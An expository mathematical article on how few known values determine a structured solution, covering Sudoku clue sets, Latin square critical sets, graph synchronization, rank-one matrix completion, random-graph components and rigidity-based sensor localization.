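# How Many Known Facts Determine a Structured Solution: Matrix Completion, Minimum Clues and Sparse Verification

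## What it means for a few facts to determine the rest

Many problems consist of unknown values and rules that relate them. In a Sudoku, the unknowns are the missing digits, and the rules forbid repeating a digit in any row, column or block. A surveyor may know the distances between landmarks and want their positions. A statistician filling the gaps in a table may assume that every row is a mixture of a few patterns. In each case, a small number of known values can determine the others. Newspapers usually print around 25 of a Sudoku's 81 digits, and these, together with the rules, determine the other 56 or so.

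Several fields have separately asked how few known values are enough to determine the rest, and they have given the answer different names. The statistician John Nelder raised the question in 1977 for Latin squares, square arrays in which each symbol appears once in every row and column, and used the term "critical sets". *Teaching dimension, VC dimension and critical sets for Latin squares* (Hatami and Qian, 2016) lists some of the other names: defining sets for block designs and graph colourings, forcing sets for matchings, and teaching sets or witness sets in learning theory, where a teacher tries to show a pupil just enough to rule out every concept but one.

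### Unknowns, constraints and anchors

Three yes-or-no claims, A, B and C, can be answered in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. If A and B are known to have the same answer, four of these remain. If B and C are also known to have different answers, only two remain: yes-yes-no and no-no-yes. If someone then looks up A and finds that the answer is yes, B must be yes and C must be no, so neither has to be looked up.

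The two links are *constraints*, which are rules that forbid some combinations of values. The looked-up answer is an *anchor*, an unknown whose true value comes from outside. In a puzzle an anchor is a clue, and in a matrix it is an observed entry. The *solution set* contains every assignment that satisfies all the constraints and matches all the anchors. Adding an anchor can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If exactly one assignment remains, it is the *unique completion*, and the anchors form a *defining set*. The solution set can also become empty. If the lookups return yes for both A and C, no assignment fits, so at least one anchor or link must be wrong.

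### Degrees of freedom

The two links left one yes/no choice open, and one anchor settled it. The number of independent values needed to describe a solution is its number of *degrees of freedom*. For numbers related by equations, this works much like dimension in geometry. *Linearizing Algebraic Matroids* (2025) illustrates it with a two-by-two table, with a and b above c and d, where ad = bc. Any three entries can vary freely, and they usually determine the fourth, as in d = bc/a. So the table has four unknowns and three degrees of freedom.

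The number of degrees of freedom is often a good first guess at how many anchors are needed, but it can be wrong even in very small cases. Three anchors, for example, do not always determine the table.

Anchors can be redundant. Suppose there are four claims, where A has the same truth value as B, and C has the same truth value as D. There are two degrees of freedom, but using A and B as the two anchors fixes only one of them and gives no information about C or D.

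Even the right number of well-placed anchors can leave more than one completion, because an equation can have more than one root. The equation x² + y² = 25 has one degree of freedom, but the anchor x = 3 leaves both y = 4 and y = −4. In the terminology of *Computing Algebraic Matroids* (2014), a *base* is a set of coordinates, as many as there are degrees of freedom, that can take arbitrary typical values and leave only finitely many completions. Its *base degree* is the number of completions it leaves, including complex ones, which is two for the circle.

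Special values can also prevent the three anchors from determining the fourth entry. If a = 0, b = 0 and c = 5 in the 2 × 2 table, the equation becomes 0 = 0, so d could be anything. This is why we only *expect* the anchors to determine d.

### Four questions inside "how many anchors"

A 4 × 4 Sudoku helps to separate several questions that sound alike. It uses the digits 1 to 4 and has four blocks of 2 × 2 cells. There are 288 completed grids, but only two types up to symmetry. *Shi Doku*, a page by Sourendu Gupta of the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research, gives a full census of the clue sets that determine each grid. Gupta made the census with Ed Russell.

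One can ask for the fewest anchors that determine a particular solution, or for the smallest such number among all solutions. These questions are easy to confuse in 4 × 4 Sudoku because the answer to both is four, whichever of the 288 grids is chosen. *On the size of the minimum critical set of a Latin square*, by Ghandehari, Hatami and Mahmoodian, uses scs(L) for the fewest anchors that determine a particular Latin square L, and scs(n) for the smallest value of scs(L) among all Latin squares with n rows.

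The two numbers can be as far apart as possible. If exactly one of n closed boxes holds a coin, each solution is determined by a single anchor, the contents of the box with the coin. If the rule is weakened to "at most one box holds a coin", there is one more solution, in which every box is empty. That solution needs all n anchors, since any unopened box might hold the coin, while the other solutions still need only one. *Witness sets* (Cohen, Randriam and Zémor, 2009) gives this example in the form of strings of zeros and ones.

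A puzzle setter chooses which cells to reveal after seeing the finished grid. Choosing them before seeing any values is harder. In 4×4 Sudoku, four fixed cells can show at most 4⁴ = 256 combinations of digits, too few to distinguish all 288 grids, so a fixed list of cells that works for every grid must have at least five. The setter can use only four because the choice of cells also carries information.

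A third question is how likely a given number of randomly placed anchors is to determine the grid. Four well-chosen clues are enough for every grid in Gupta and Russell's census, but four random ones nearly always fail. There are 1,820 ways to pick four cells out of 16, and only 12 of them (less than 1%) determine a grid of the first type, while 128 (about 7%) determine a grid of the second. With eight random cells, the shares rise to 70% and 85%.

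Finally, we can ask how many anchors are enough wherever they fall. Let N be the number of cells, and suppose that any two solutions differ in at least d of them. If at most d − 1 cells are blank, two different solutions still differ in at least one anchored cell, so any N − d + 1 anchors are enough. *Lecture Notes on Channel Coding* (2016) gives this argument for error-correcting codes, where the solutions are the permitted messages and the blanks are symbols lost in transmission. If d is the exact minimum, no smaller number is always enough, because blanking the d cells where two closest solutions differ leaves N − d anchors that fit both.

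For Sudoku, d is 4. Changing one digit in a completed grid forces another change in its row and another in its column, so at least two rows must each change in at least two places. Swapping two digits around the corners of a suitable rectangle changes exactly four cells. Any 13 clues therefore determine a 4 × 4 grid, but 12 may not. An ordinary 9 × 9 grid needs 78 clues for the same guarantee. *There is no 16-Clue Sudoku* (McGuire, Tugemann and Civario, 2012) shows a grid that has two completions when four digits are deleted, leaving 77 clues, although 17 well-placed clues can determine some grids.

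In some structures with k degrees of freedom, any k anchors determine the rest, whatever their positions. The three linked claims are an example, since looking up any one of them settles the other two. Such structures are very rare for yes/no unknowns. Apart from versions that relabel some of the answers, the lecture notes list only three: no constraints, every unknown copying every other, and a single rule that the number of yeses is even, where any n − 1 of the n answers determine the last.

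### Minimal is not the same as minimum

A defining set is *minimal*, or *critical*, if removing any one anchor stops it from being a defining set. It is *minimum* if no defining set for the same solution has fewer anchors. *Critical Sets in Latin Squares and Associated Structures* (Bean, 2001) gives a small example of a critical set in a 3 × 3 Latin square on the symbols 0, 1 and 2, with 0 in the top left corner and 2 in the centre. The top middle cell shares its row with the 0 and its column with the 2, so it must hold 1, and the other cells follow in the same way. If either anchor is removed, there are four possible completions.

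Every minimum set is minimal, because if an anchor could be dropped and the completion were still unique, the remaining anchors would form a smaller defining set. Bean (2026), in *A counting proof for the smallest critical set in a Latin square*, therefore uses one number for the size of both the smallest critical set and the smallest defining set. But a minimal set need not be minimum. In 4 × 4 Sudoku, a grid of the first type has 284 minimal clue sets, of which 12 have four clues, 256 have five and 16 have six. Someone who starts from the full grid and erases redundant clues one at a time until none are left may well stop at five or six clues and never learn that four would have been enough.

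For polynomial equations with typical values, if we allow finitely many completions, the bases from the discussion of degrees of freedom all have the same size, which is the dimension (*The algebraic matroid of the funtf variety*, 2018). Erasing redundant anchors one at a time therefore always ends at the smallest number, which is not guaranteed in Sudoku.

### The counting bound

There is a lower bound on the number of anchors that uses nothing about the constraints except how many solutions they leave. Suppose there are N cells and q symbols. To write down a set of k anchors, one picks the k cells, in C(N, k) ways (the number of ways to choose k things from N), and then a symbol for each, in q^k ways. Each such list has at most one unique completion. So k anchors can single out at most

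C(N, k) × q^k

solutions between them. If there are more solutions than this, at least one of them needs more than k anchors. Allowing lists with *fewer* than k anchors does not help, as Eppstein and Zhang (2026), in *Sudoku Grids That Require Many Clues*, point out, because one can always pad a shorter list with extra correct clues.

In 4 × 4 Sudoku, one clue can be chosen in 16 × 4 = 64 ways. Each choice determines at most one grid, so at least 224 of the 288 grids need two or more clues. Two clues can be chosen in 120 × 16 = 1,920 ways, which is more than 288, so this count can't show that any grid needs three. The true minimum is four for every grid. In 9 × 9 Sudoku, ten clues can be chosen in about 6.55 × 10²¹ ways, slightly fewer than the roughly 6.67 × 10²¹ grids, so some grid needs at least 11.

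The bound is so weak because the formula counts every list of anchors as if it picked out a different solution. For four clues on the small grid there are 465,920 lists, and according to the census only 25,728 of them, about one in 18, have exactly one completion. The others have several completions or none. The 288 grids have an average of about 89 of these 25,728 lists each, though the bound requires only one per grid. Ghandehari and colleagues remove some of this overcounting for Latin squares by counting only lists that obey the rules, which excludes, for example, lists that repeat a symbol within a row.

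Even a sharper count of this kind can show only that some or most solutions need many anchors. It cannot show that every solution does, because a single solution that needs very few anchors uses up only one list. Proving that all 288 small grids need four clues therefore requires looking at the rules. For example, if neither 3 nor 4 appears among the clues, exchanging all the 3s and 4s in a completed grid gives a second completion. The same is true of any two digits, so at least three of the four must appear, and every grid needs at least three clues, which is already a stronger result than the count gives. The counting bound also cannot show that a given number of anchors is enough, or where to put them.

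### Unique does not mean true

Whether a completion is unique depends only on the constraints and the anchors, so one can check it without knowing the true answers. A unique completion is the true one if the true assignment satisfies every constraint and agrees with every anchor, because the true assignment is then in the solution set, which has only one member. Without both conditions, this conclusion does not follow.

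Suppose the true answers to the three claims are yes, yes and no. If somebody looks up A and writes down no by mistake, the unique completion is no-no-yes, which is wrong on all three. The links don't reveal the mistake, because either value of A fits them. A second anchor would have exposed it, because "no" for A and "yes" for B contradict the first link. Somebody who looked up all three and made at most one error could even correct it by choosing whichever of the two solutions agrees with more of the anchors. Anchors beyond the minimum aren't needed for uniqueness, but they make it possible to catch errors.

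That repair relies on the links being right. Suppose instead that the true answers are yes, yes and yes, so the second link, "B and C differ", is false. Someone who looks up only A gets the unique completion yes-yes-no and is wrong about C with no warning. Looking up all three produces a contradiction, but the solution closest to the three correct anchors is still yes-yes-no. Anyone who trusts the links over the anchors will therefore change C from yes, which was right, to no.

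## Parts of a constraint graph that no anchor reaches

Two separate pairs of linked claims need an anchor in each pair. The general case can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each yes/no claim and a line for each "same" or "different" link. A *component* is a maximal group of claims connected by chains of links. A claim without links is a component by itself.

*2-Xor revisited* (de Panafieu, Gardy and colleagues, 2015) studies formulas built from such links and gives an example with seven claims. Claims 1 and 3 have different answers, claims 2 and 3 have the same answer, and so do claims 5 and 6. These links split the claims into four components: {1, 2, 3}, {5, 6}, {4} and {7}. Of the 2⁷ = 128 ways to answer the seven claims, 2⁴ = 16 satisfy the links.

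### Two solutions per component

Suppose that at least one assignment satisfies all the links, as the true one does if the links are correct. The value of any one claim in a component determines all the others, because chains of links connect them and each link either copies a value ("same") or reverses it ("different"). Each component therefore has at most two solutions, one for each value of that claim. It has exactly two, because reversing every answer in a solution keeps equal answers equal and different answers different. No link joins two components, so the choices are independent and c components leave 2^c assignments.

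An anchor picks one of the two solutions of its component. If a component has no anchor, reversing all its answers gives another assignment that fits every link and every anchor. So one anchor per component is necessary and sufficient to determine all the answers. If u components have no anchor, 2^u assignments remain, however many anchors the other components have. For example, if 90 of 100 claims form one component and the other ten have no links, looking up all 90 leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 assignments. Looking up one claim in each of the 11 components leaves only one assignment.

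Any claim in a component will do as its anchor, so every minimal set of anchors is also a minimum one.

All this assumes that the links don't contradict one another. If A = B and B = C but A ≠ C, there is no solution. In general, a solution exists exactly when every closed loop contains an even number of "different" links. Frank Harary had proved this theorem by 1953, and Zaslavsky (2013) presents it in *Matrices in the Theory of Signed Simple Graphs*.

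The usual proof also separates the links that determine answers from those that only check them. Each component has a *spanning tree*, a set of links that connects all its claims without forming a loop. The links in a tree can never conflict. Given a value for any one claim, we can work out the others along the tree, then test each remaining link against the result. With n claims, m links and c components, the trees use n − c links, which leaves m − n + c as checks.

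The links in a component divide its claims into two groups with opposite answers. Zaslavsky notes that this division is unique exactly when the graph is connected. The links can't determine which group has the yes answers, and the anchor adds only that information.

### Clocks, angles and the free shift

Nearly the same argument works for unknowns with more than two values. Suppose the unknowns are the errors of several clocks, and each link is a measured difference between two of these errors. If we know the error of one clock, we can find the others in its component by adding differences along a chain of links. If we don't know any of the errors in a component, we can add an hour to all of them and fit the measurements equally well.

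The general problem is called *synchronization*. Its unknowns g₁, …, gₙ belong to a group, meaning a collection of things, such as shifts or rotations, that one can combine and undo. A link between i and j gives the relative value gᵢgⱼ⁻¹. Multiplying every unknown on the right by the same element a has no effect on it:

(gᵢa)(gⱼa)⁻¹ = gᵢ a a⁻¹ gⱼ⁻¹ = gᵢgⱼ⁻¹.

The element a is the *free shift*. Romanov and Gavish (2018), in *The Noise-Sensitivity Phase Transition in Spectral Group Synchronization Over Compact Groups*, explain that exact measurements determine the unknowns up to one such shift if and only if the graph is connected. If it isn't, each component has its own shift. For yes/no claims, the group has two elements. In another case, from electron microscopy, the unknowns are the orientations of a molecule in many separate pictures. If the graph has c components, a group with q elements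 leaves q^c solutions, and clock errors that can be any real number leave infinitely many. In both cases c anchors are enough, one in each component.

When links are inexact, extra anchors in a component do help. *Cramér-Rao bounds for synchronization of rotations* (Boumal, Singer and colleagues, 2012) derives a lower limit on the error of any unbiased estimate when the errors are small. The result requires at least one anchor in every component. The limit is zero at an anchor and small for unknowns with strong connections to anchors. In a row of 11 clocks with equally noisy measurements of the differences between neighbours, anchoring both ends instead of one halves the variance of the best estimate for the middle clock.

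Yes/no answers also become less reliable with distance from an anchor. The answer at the end of a chain is right when an even number of its links are wrong. If each link independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the probability of a right answer after ten links is (1 + 0.9¹⁰)/2, or about 67%, compared with 50% for a random guess.

### Completing a rank-one matrix

In a rank-one matrix, every row is a multiple of the same row, so each entry is the product of a row factor and a column factor, mᵢⱼ = xᵢyⱼ. We can represent the known entries as a graph with a dot for each row and each column, and a line joining row i to column j if mᵢⱼ is known. Each known entry is still an anchor for the table, but in this graph it links two unknown factors, xᵢ and yⱼ.

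If the entries are nonzero, this is again synchronization. Writing zⱼ for 1/yⱼ turns the product xᵢyⱼ into the ratio mᵢⱼ = xᵢ/zⱼ, so a known entry gives the relative size of two unknowns. The free shift, for example doubling every row factor and halving every column factor, changes no entry, so a connected graph needs no further anchor. But if there are two components, rescaling only one of them changes the entries where a row of one meets a column of the other. Zhang, Dumitriu and Nie (2026) state in *Rank One Completion for Higher Order Tensors* that if the known entries are nonzero and have a rank-one completion, that completion is unique exactly when the graph is connected.

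Király and Tomioka (2012), in *A Combinatorial Algebraic Approach for the Identifiability of Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, illustrate this with a 3 × 3 matrix whose rows are (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (4, 8, 12). Here are two ways to reveal five of its nine entries, with dots for the missing ones:

```
1  2  3        1  ·  3
·  4  ·        ·  4  ·
4  ·  ·        4  ·  12
```

The graph on the left is connected. The second column is twice the first, as the top row shows, so the 4 in the centre must have a 2 to its left. The third column is three times the first, so the second row ends in 6. The last row is four times the top row, which gives 8 and 12.

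On the right, the first and third rows form one component with the first and third columns, while the second row and the second column form another. All four missing entries lie between the two components. If the top middle cell is any nonzero number t, the bottom middle cell must be 4t and the second row must be 4/t, 4, 12/t. The true matrix has t = 2, but t = 1 gives the rows (1, 1, 3), (4, 4, 12) and (4, 4, 12), which also have rank one. Five entries in the right places would have been enough, but here one is redundant because 1, 3 and 4 already imply the 12 in the bottom right corner.

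According to Kubjas and Rosen's *Matrix Completion for the Independence Model* (2016), if a pattern is disconnected and there are no zeros, the known entries determine exactly those missing entries whose row and column are in the same component. Each of these can be calculated by following a path of known entries from its row to its column, alternately multiplying and dividing by them.

For a rank-one matrix, a connected graph with r rows and s columns needs at least r + s − 1 known entries, which is also the matrix's number of degrees of freedom. *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory* (2009) shows that the smallest patterns that work are trees. A 100 × 100 matrix therefore needs only 199 of its 10,000 entries, if they form a tree. Garamvölgyi, Jackson and colleagues report that no such exact criterion is known for matrices of rank two or more, in *Sufficient conditions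 for the bipartite rigidity, symmetric completability and hyperconnectivity of graphs* (2025).

### How many links replace an anchor

More links usually mean fewer components, so links can replace anchors. To see at what rate, suppose we link each pair of n = 10,000 claims independently with probability γ/n, and that all the links are correct. The average number of links per claim, or *mean degree*, is then very nearly γ.

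Some claims will have no links. A given claim has n − 1 possible links, and each is absent with probability 1 − γ/n, so the claim is isolated with probability

(1 − γ/n)ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ e^(−γ).

On average there are n e^(−γ) isolated claims, and each needs its own anchor. At a mean degree of 3 this already makes 498.

To count all the components, we also need the size of the largest. In 1960 Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved that this size changes abruptly at a mean degree of 1. Below 1, the largest component has on the order of ln n claims. Above 1, one *giant component* contains a fixed share s of all claims, where s is the positive solution of 1 − e^(−γs) − s = 0 (*A View From The Bridge Spanning Combinatorics and Probability*, 2021).

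The formula for the number of components comes from Engel, Monasson and Hartmann, in *On large deviation properties of Erdös-Rényi random graphs*. For large n it is approximately

n(1 − s)(1 − γ(1 − s)/2).

There are n(1 − s) claims outside the giant component, and each has on average γ(1 − s) links to others outside it. Multiplying these two numbers and dividing by two, because each link joins two claims, gives the number of links among these claims. Nearly all the small components are trees, so each link reduces the number of components by one.

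| Mean degree | Links | Components, or anchors needed | Isolated claims | Share of claims in the largest component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 3,679 | a few percent |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,619 | 1,353 | 80% |
| 3 | 15,000 | 542 | 498 | 94% |
| 5 | 25,000 | 69 | 67 | 99.3% |
| 9.2 | 46,000 | one or two | 1 | over 99.9% |

When the mean degree γ is below 1, s is zero and the formula becomes n(1 − γ/2). *The number of connected components in sub-critical random graph processes* (Corujo, 2024) shows that the actual number of components stays close to this value. At a mean degree of 0.5, for example, there are about 7,500 components, with a standard deviation of about 50.

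The first 5,000 links reduce the number of anchors needed by about 5,000, or one each. Raising the mean degree from 3 to 5 takes 10,000 more links but reduces the number by only about 470. A new link removes the need for an anchor only if it joins two components, and by then most new links have both ends in the giant component. Links that join no components can still serve as checks, and the formula m − n + c gives about 5,500 checks at a mean degree of 3.

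Most of the anchors go to a small minority of claims. At a mean degree of 3, one anchor in the giant component settles about 9,400 claims, and the remaining 600 or so need another 541 anchors. Someone who can leave those 600 open could stop after the first anchor. Settling every claim also requires placing one anchor in each component. If we chose 542 claims at random, about 510 would be in the giant component, where one is enough, and about 470 isolated claims would remain open.

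The last isolated claims disappear when the mean degree is near ln n, which is 9.2 for 10,000 claims. At a mean degree of ln n + b, the probability that the whole graph is connected is approximately e^(−e^(−b)), a limit given in *Exploring connectivity of random subgraphs of a graph* (2010). This probability is about 37% at b = 0, where the chance of exactly one isolated claim is about the same. It reaches 95% at a mean degree of about 12.2, or 61,000 links. Someone who could choose the links would need only 9,999. Randomly chosen matrix entries are inefficient for the same reason. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) notes that connecting the rows and columns of an n × n matrix takes on the order of n log n random entries, although a tree connects them with only 2n − 1.

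Links between real claims are unlikely to be spread this evenly, since claims about the same subject tend to be related. Suppose the 10,000 claims form 1,000 groups of ten, with every pair linked within a group and no links between groups. The mean degree is 9, almost enough to connect a random graph, but this graph has 1,000 components and requires an anchor in each.

### Links that work in only one direction

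"Same" and "different" are unusually strong constraints because an answer at either end of the link settles the other end. "If A then B" is weaker because it forbids only one of the four combinations, A true and B false. If A is true, B must be true, and if B is false, A must be false, but finding that A is false or that B is true leaves the other open. "Not both" is also weak because finding that one end is true forces the other to be false, but finding that one end is false settles nothing about the other.

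With such links, a connected graph may still need many anchors. Suppose one claim is that a shop was closed all day, and 20 others are that particular customers bought something there that day. A "not both" link joins the first claim to each of the others, so all 21 are in one component. If the shop was closed, anchoring that claim settles the other 20. If it was open and at least one of the 20 customers bought something, all 20 customer claims need anchors, because one customer's purchase has no bearing on another's. If it was open but none of them bought anything, all 21 claims need anchors, because the lack of purchases doesn't show that the shop was open. The graph is the same in all three cases, so the number of anchors depends on the true answers, whereas with "same" and "different" links it depends on the graph alone.

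A chain of "if … then" links can be much easier. Suppose the claims are "the river rose above 1 metre", "above 2 metres" and so on up to n metres. Each claim implies the one before it, so there are only n + 1 solutions. Two anchors are enough if one is the highest level the river passed and the other is the next level up. If the river passed every level or none, one anchor is enough. But a list of anchors chosen before the solution is known must include all n claims, because neighbouring solutions differ in only one claim.

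When a graph has only these two kinds of weak link, the anchors can determine a unique solution only if every true claim either has an anchor or follows, through a chain of "if … then" links, from a true claim that has one. If some true claims meet neither condition, they can all be changed from yes to no. This breaks no "if … then" link, because everything that follows from a remaining yes is still a yes, and it breaks no "not both" link, because it only removes yeses. None of the changed claims has an anchor, so the new assignment is a second solution that fits the anchors.

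"If … then" links can be as strong as "same" links when they form a loop. If A implies B, B implies C and C implies A, all three have the same answer, and one anchor settles them. "Not both" links may remain weak however many there are. If every pair of n claims has one, at most one claim can be true, as with the boxes of which at most one holds a coin. If all the claims are false, settling them still takes n anchors.

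## How many anchors locate points from measured distances

A sensor inside a building may have no GPS signal but can often measure its distance to nearby sensors. *Sensor network localization* is the problem of finding every sensor's position from these distances and the known positions of a few sensors, called *anchors*. *A Theory of Network Localization* (Aspnes, Eren and colleagues, 2004) represents the network as a graph, with a dot, or *node*, for each sensor and a line between each pair of nodes whose distance is known.

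One anchor in each component was enough for clocks linked by measured differences because a difference has a sign, but a distance doesn't include a direction. On a line, a node 3 metres from an anchor can be to its left or its right, and in the plane it can be anywhere on a circle around the anchor. Infinitely many arrangements can therefore fit the measured distances, even in a connected network.

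### Three anchors in the plane

Suppose we know all the distances between some nodes in the plane but none of their positions. We can draw a map with the right shape, but sliding, turning or flipping the map changes no distance. One anchor stops the sliding, but the map can still turn around it. A second anchor stops the turning, but we can still reflect the map across the line through both anchors without changing any distance. A third anchor rules out the reflection if it isn't on that line, since the reflection doesn't move points on the line. In three dimensions this takes four anchors that don't lie in one plane, and in d dimensions it takes d + 1.

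These anchors fix the map's position, while its shape depends on the distances. Since we can calculate the distance between any two anchors, Aspnes and colleagues add a line between every pair of anchors and call the result the *grounded graph*. With at least d + 1 suitably placed anchors, the network has a unique completion exactly when the distances in the grounded graph allow only one shape.

### Moving and folding

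Four rods hinged into a square can shift into a diamond without any rod changing length. A network is *rigid*, or locally rigid, if it cannot deform continuously in this way. It is *globally rigid* if every arrangement with the same measured distances can be obtained by sliding, turning or reflecting the whole network.

A diagonal rod makes the square rigid but not globally rigid (Cruickshank, Jackson and colleagues, 2025, *Rigidity of Graphs and Frameworks*). The rod divides the square into two triangles, and one can fold over the rod onto the other.

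The same happens with less regular shapes. Suppose A = (2, 3), B = (0, 0), C = (6, 0) and D = (3, −4), and we know every distance except the one from A to D. Moving D to (3, 4) changes none of the five known distances, although D can't slide there without changing at least one of them on the way. Even if A, B and C are anchors, we can't tell from these distances which position is right. Measuring the distance from A to D would tell us, because it is about 7.1 in the original arrangement and 1.4 in the folded one.

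Sometimes a missing measurement is enough to rule out an arrangement. *Distributed Localization of Wireless Sensor Network Using Communication Wheel* (2020) considers nodes that measure every distance up to a fixed range and none beyond it. If the range is 6.5, the folded arrangement is impossible, because A and D would be within range and their distance would have been measured. Under this rule, a network can have a unique completion even if its graph is not globally rigid.

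### Counting the distances

In the plane, n nodes have 2n coordinates and so 2n degrees of freedom. Sliding the whole network accounts for two of them and turning it accounts for one. Reflection doesn't count because it isn't a continuous movement. Each distance removes at most one degree of freedom, so a rigid network needs at least 2n − 3 distances. In space, there are three ways to slide the network and three ways to turn it, so it needs at least 3n − 6.

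The right number of distances can still fail to fix the points if the distances are in the wrong places. *Uniqueness of Low-Rank Matrix Completion by Rigidity Theory* gives the example of four nodes with all six distances between them and a fifth node attached by a single distance. The total is the required seven (2 × 5 − 3), but the fifth node can still move in a circle. Five distances would have made the first four nodes rigid, so the sixth is surplus.

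Gerard Laman proved in 1970 that, for nodes in typical positions, 2n − 3 distances make a network of n nodes rigid exactly when no subset of n′ nodes has more than 2n′ − 3 distances among its members. A network with more distances is rigid if 2n − 3 of them meet this condition. In *Globally Rigid Augmentation of Rigid Graphs*, Király and Mihálykó also credit Hilda Pollaczek-Geiringer, who published on the question in 1927.

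One can also test rigidity with linear algebra. Give each node i a position pᵢ and an unknown velocity vᵢ. At the first instant, a movement leaves the distance between i and j unchanged if

(pᵢ − pⱼ) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) = 0.

Each distance gives one such equation. The network is rigid if the only solutions slide or turn it as a whole, and the matrix of the equations then has rank 2n − 3. Almost any positions give the same rank, so the true ones aren't needed, and *A Tutorial on Infrastructure Self-Calibration for Radio-Based Indoor Positioning* (2026) recommends using random coordinates.

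### When a plane network has only one shape

In 1992 Bruce Hendrickson proved that a network of four or more nodes in typical positions in the plane needs two further properties to be globally rigid. One is that the graph must be *3-connected*, meaning that it stays connected after any two nodes are removed. If removing two nodes separates the graph, reflecting one side in the line through those two nodes changes no measured distance, which is how the two triangles fold.

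The network must also be *redundantly rigid*, meaning it stays rigid after losing any one distance. Aspnes and colleagues illustrate this with two triangles joined by three links, one from each corner of the first to a corner of the second. This network has six nodes and nine distances, which is exactly 2n − 3, and it is both rigid and 3-connected. But if we remove one link, one triangle can swing relative to the other until the missing distance returns to its original value. Putting the link back then gives a second arrangement.

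Jackson and Jordán (2005), in *Connected rigidity matroids and unique realizations of graphs*, completed the proof that in the plane these two conditions are also sufficient. The smallest network that meets both has four nodes and all six distances between them. According to Jackson and Jordán (2008), in *Graph theoretic techniques in the analysis of uniquely localizable sensor networks*, high connectivity is enough by itself, since every network that stays connected after the removal of any five nodes is globally rigid. Some networks that stay connected after the removal of any four nodes, but not any five, are not even rigid.

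In three or more dimensions, Hendrickson's conditions are still necessary but no longer sufficient. Cruickshank and colleagues say that finding an exact condition on the graph is a major open problem, although a randomized algorithm can test any particular graph.

The theorem gives a minimum number of distances for a plane network with m anchors, where m is at least three. The other n − m nodes have 2(n − m) unknown coordinates, and each distance can account for one. Because the network must stay rigid after losing any one distance, it needs at least

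2(n − m) + 1

measured distances, not counting those between anchors. Well-chosen networks reach this minimum. With 100 nodes and three anchors it is 195 distances, out of 4,950 pairs, and each further anchor lowers it by two.

*Trilateration* is a design that needs more measurements. Each new node measures its distance to three nodes whose positions are already known. With 100 nodes, three of them anchors, this takes 291 distances, but we can calculate the positions one at a time.

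As with Sudoku clues, removing redundant distances one by one may not lead to the smallest possible number. A globally rigid network without anchors needs at least 2n − 2 distances, or 198 for 100 nodes. Garamvölgyi and Jordán (2022), in *Minimally globally rigid graphs*, prove that a network has at most 3n − 6 distances, or 294 for 100 nodes, if removing any one of them would end its global rigidity. If the network only has to be rigid, removing redundant distances always leaves 2n − 3.

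### What "generic" excludes

These theorems are about *generic* positions, a precise version of "typical" ones. Positions are generic if their coordinates satisfy no polynomial equation with rational coefficients, except those that hold for all numbers. This excludes three nodes on a line, two equal distances and even a single node with whole-number coordinates, like the nodes in the folding example. Randomly placed nodes are generic with probability one.

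Special positions can create a second arrangement. Suppose three anchors are joined to each of two other nodes, and the distance between those two nodes is unknown. The graph is 3-connected and redundantly rigid. But if the anchors lie on a line, reflecting either node in that line preserves all the known distances, so the two nodes may be on the same side or on opposite sides.

Special positions can also reduce the number of anchors needed. Two distances normally leave two possible positions in the plane. But if two anchors are 10 units apart and a node is 4 from one and 6 from the other, the node must lie on the line between them, because circles with those radii around the anchors touch at a single point. This result depends on exact measurements. If both distances are measured 0.1 too long, the circles cross at two points, each almost a full unit from the true position. If both are slightly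 too short, the circles don't meet.

The theorems assume exact distances, even for generic positions. The 2026 tutorial notes that when a network is rigid but not globally rigid, wrong arrangements fit noisy measurements almost as well as the true one. Measuring the same distances more accurately would not rule out these wrong arrangements.

### Extra anchors in place of distances

If we can't measure more distances, we can look up the positions of more points. In *Uniquely Localizable Networks with Few Anchors*, Fekete and Jordán (2006) look for the smallest set of anchors that gives a unique completion when the measured distances are fixed. In their example, the known distances are all six among nodes 1 to 4, the one between nodes 4 and 5, and the one between nodes 5 and 6.

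Three anchors aren't enough here. A node that isn't an anchor needs at least three measured distances, and nodes 5 and 6 have fewer, so both must be anchors. If node 1 is the third anchor, node 4 can be on either side of the line through nodes 1 and 5. In each case, nodes 2 and 3 can together be reflected across the line through nodes 1 and 4, which makes four possible arrangements. Anchoring node 2 as well, or measuring the distance between nodes 2 and 6, would leave only one. Anchoring node 4 instead wouldn't help, because nodes 2 and 3 could still be reflected. Anchoring only nodes 1 to 4 would be worse, because node 5 could move in a circle.

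For larger networks, Fekete and Jordán give an efficient algorithm that never uses more than three times the minimum number of anchors. Király and Mihálykó find the exact minimum when the network is already rigid, and use at most twice the minimum otherwise. In a rigid network that no single extra distance would make globally rigid, they identify separate groups of nodes called *atoms*, which are roughly the smallest parts that can fold or swing into a different arrangement. One anchor in each atom is necessary and sufficient. An extra distance joins two nodes, so it can reach at most two atoms, and replacing the anchors with distances takes at least half as many distances as anchors.

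Someone may need to locate only one node. *Characterizing globally linked pairs in graphs* (Jordán and Tanigawa, 2026) settles when a plane graph guarantees that this is possible for all generic positions, proving a conjecture from 2006. There must be at least three anchors, and the node must have three separate paths to each of them. These paths must lie in a part of the grounded graph where every two links belong to a common overdetermined group. Such a group has n′ nodes and 2n′ − 2 distances, one more than rigidity requires, with no surplus in any smaller part. An efficient algorithm can check these conditions.

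Even when the graph alone doesn't guarantee that a node's position is determined, the lengths may still determine it. Suppose v has known distances to anchors x and y, which leave two possible positions for v, one on each side of the line through x and y. A node w, whose position is unknown, is 2 units from v and 2 units from a third anchor u. If one of the possible positions for v is more than 4 units from u, no position for w fits, so v must be at the other. Jackson and Jordán show a graph of this kind in which v is determined for some lengths but not for others.

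### What semidefinite programming can certify

Knowing that only one arrangement exists doesn't tell us where the nodes are. So and Ye (2004), in *Theory of Semidefinite Programming for Sensor Network Localization*, study a method that can find the positions and prove them unique at the same time. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the unknown positions, and let Y = XᵀX, so that each entry of Y is the inner product of two positions. The squared distance between nodes i and j is then

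Yᵢᵢ − 2Yᵢⱼ + Yⱼⱼ,

which is linear in Y. The difficult part is the equation Y = XᵀX. *Semidefinite programming* replaces it with the weaker condition that Y − XᵀX is positive semidefinite, meaning that it could itself be a matrix of inner products. In geometric terms, the anchors stay in the plane but the other nodes may move into extra dimensions. This makes the problem convex, and standard algorithms can solve it efficiently.

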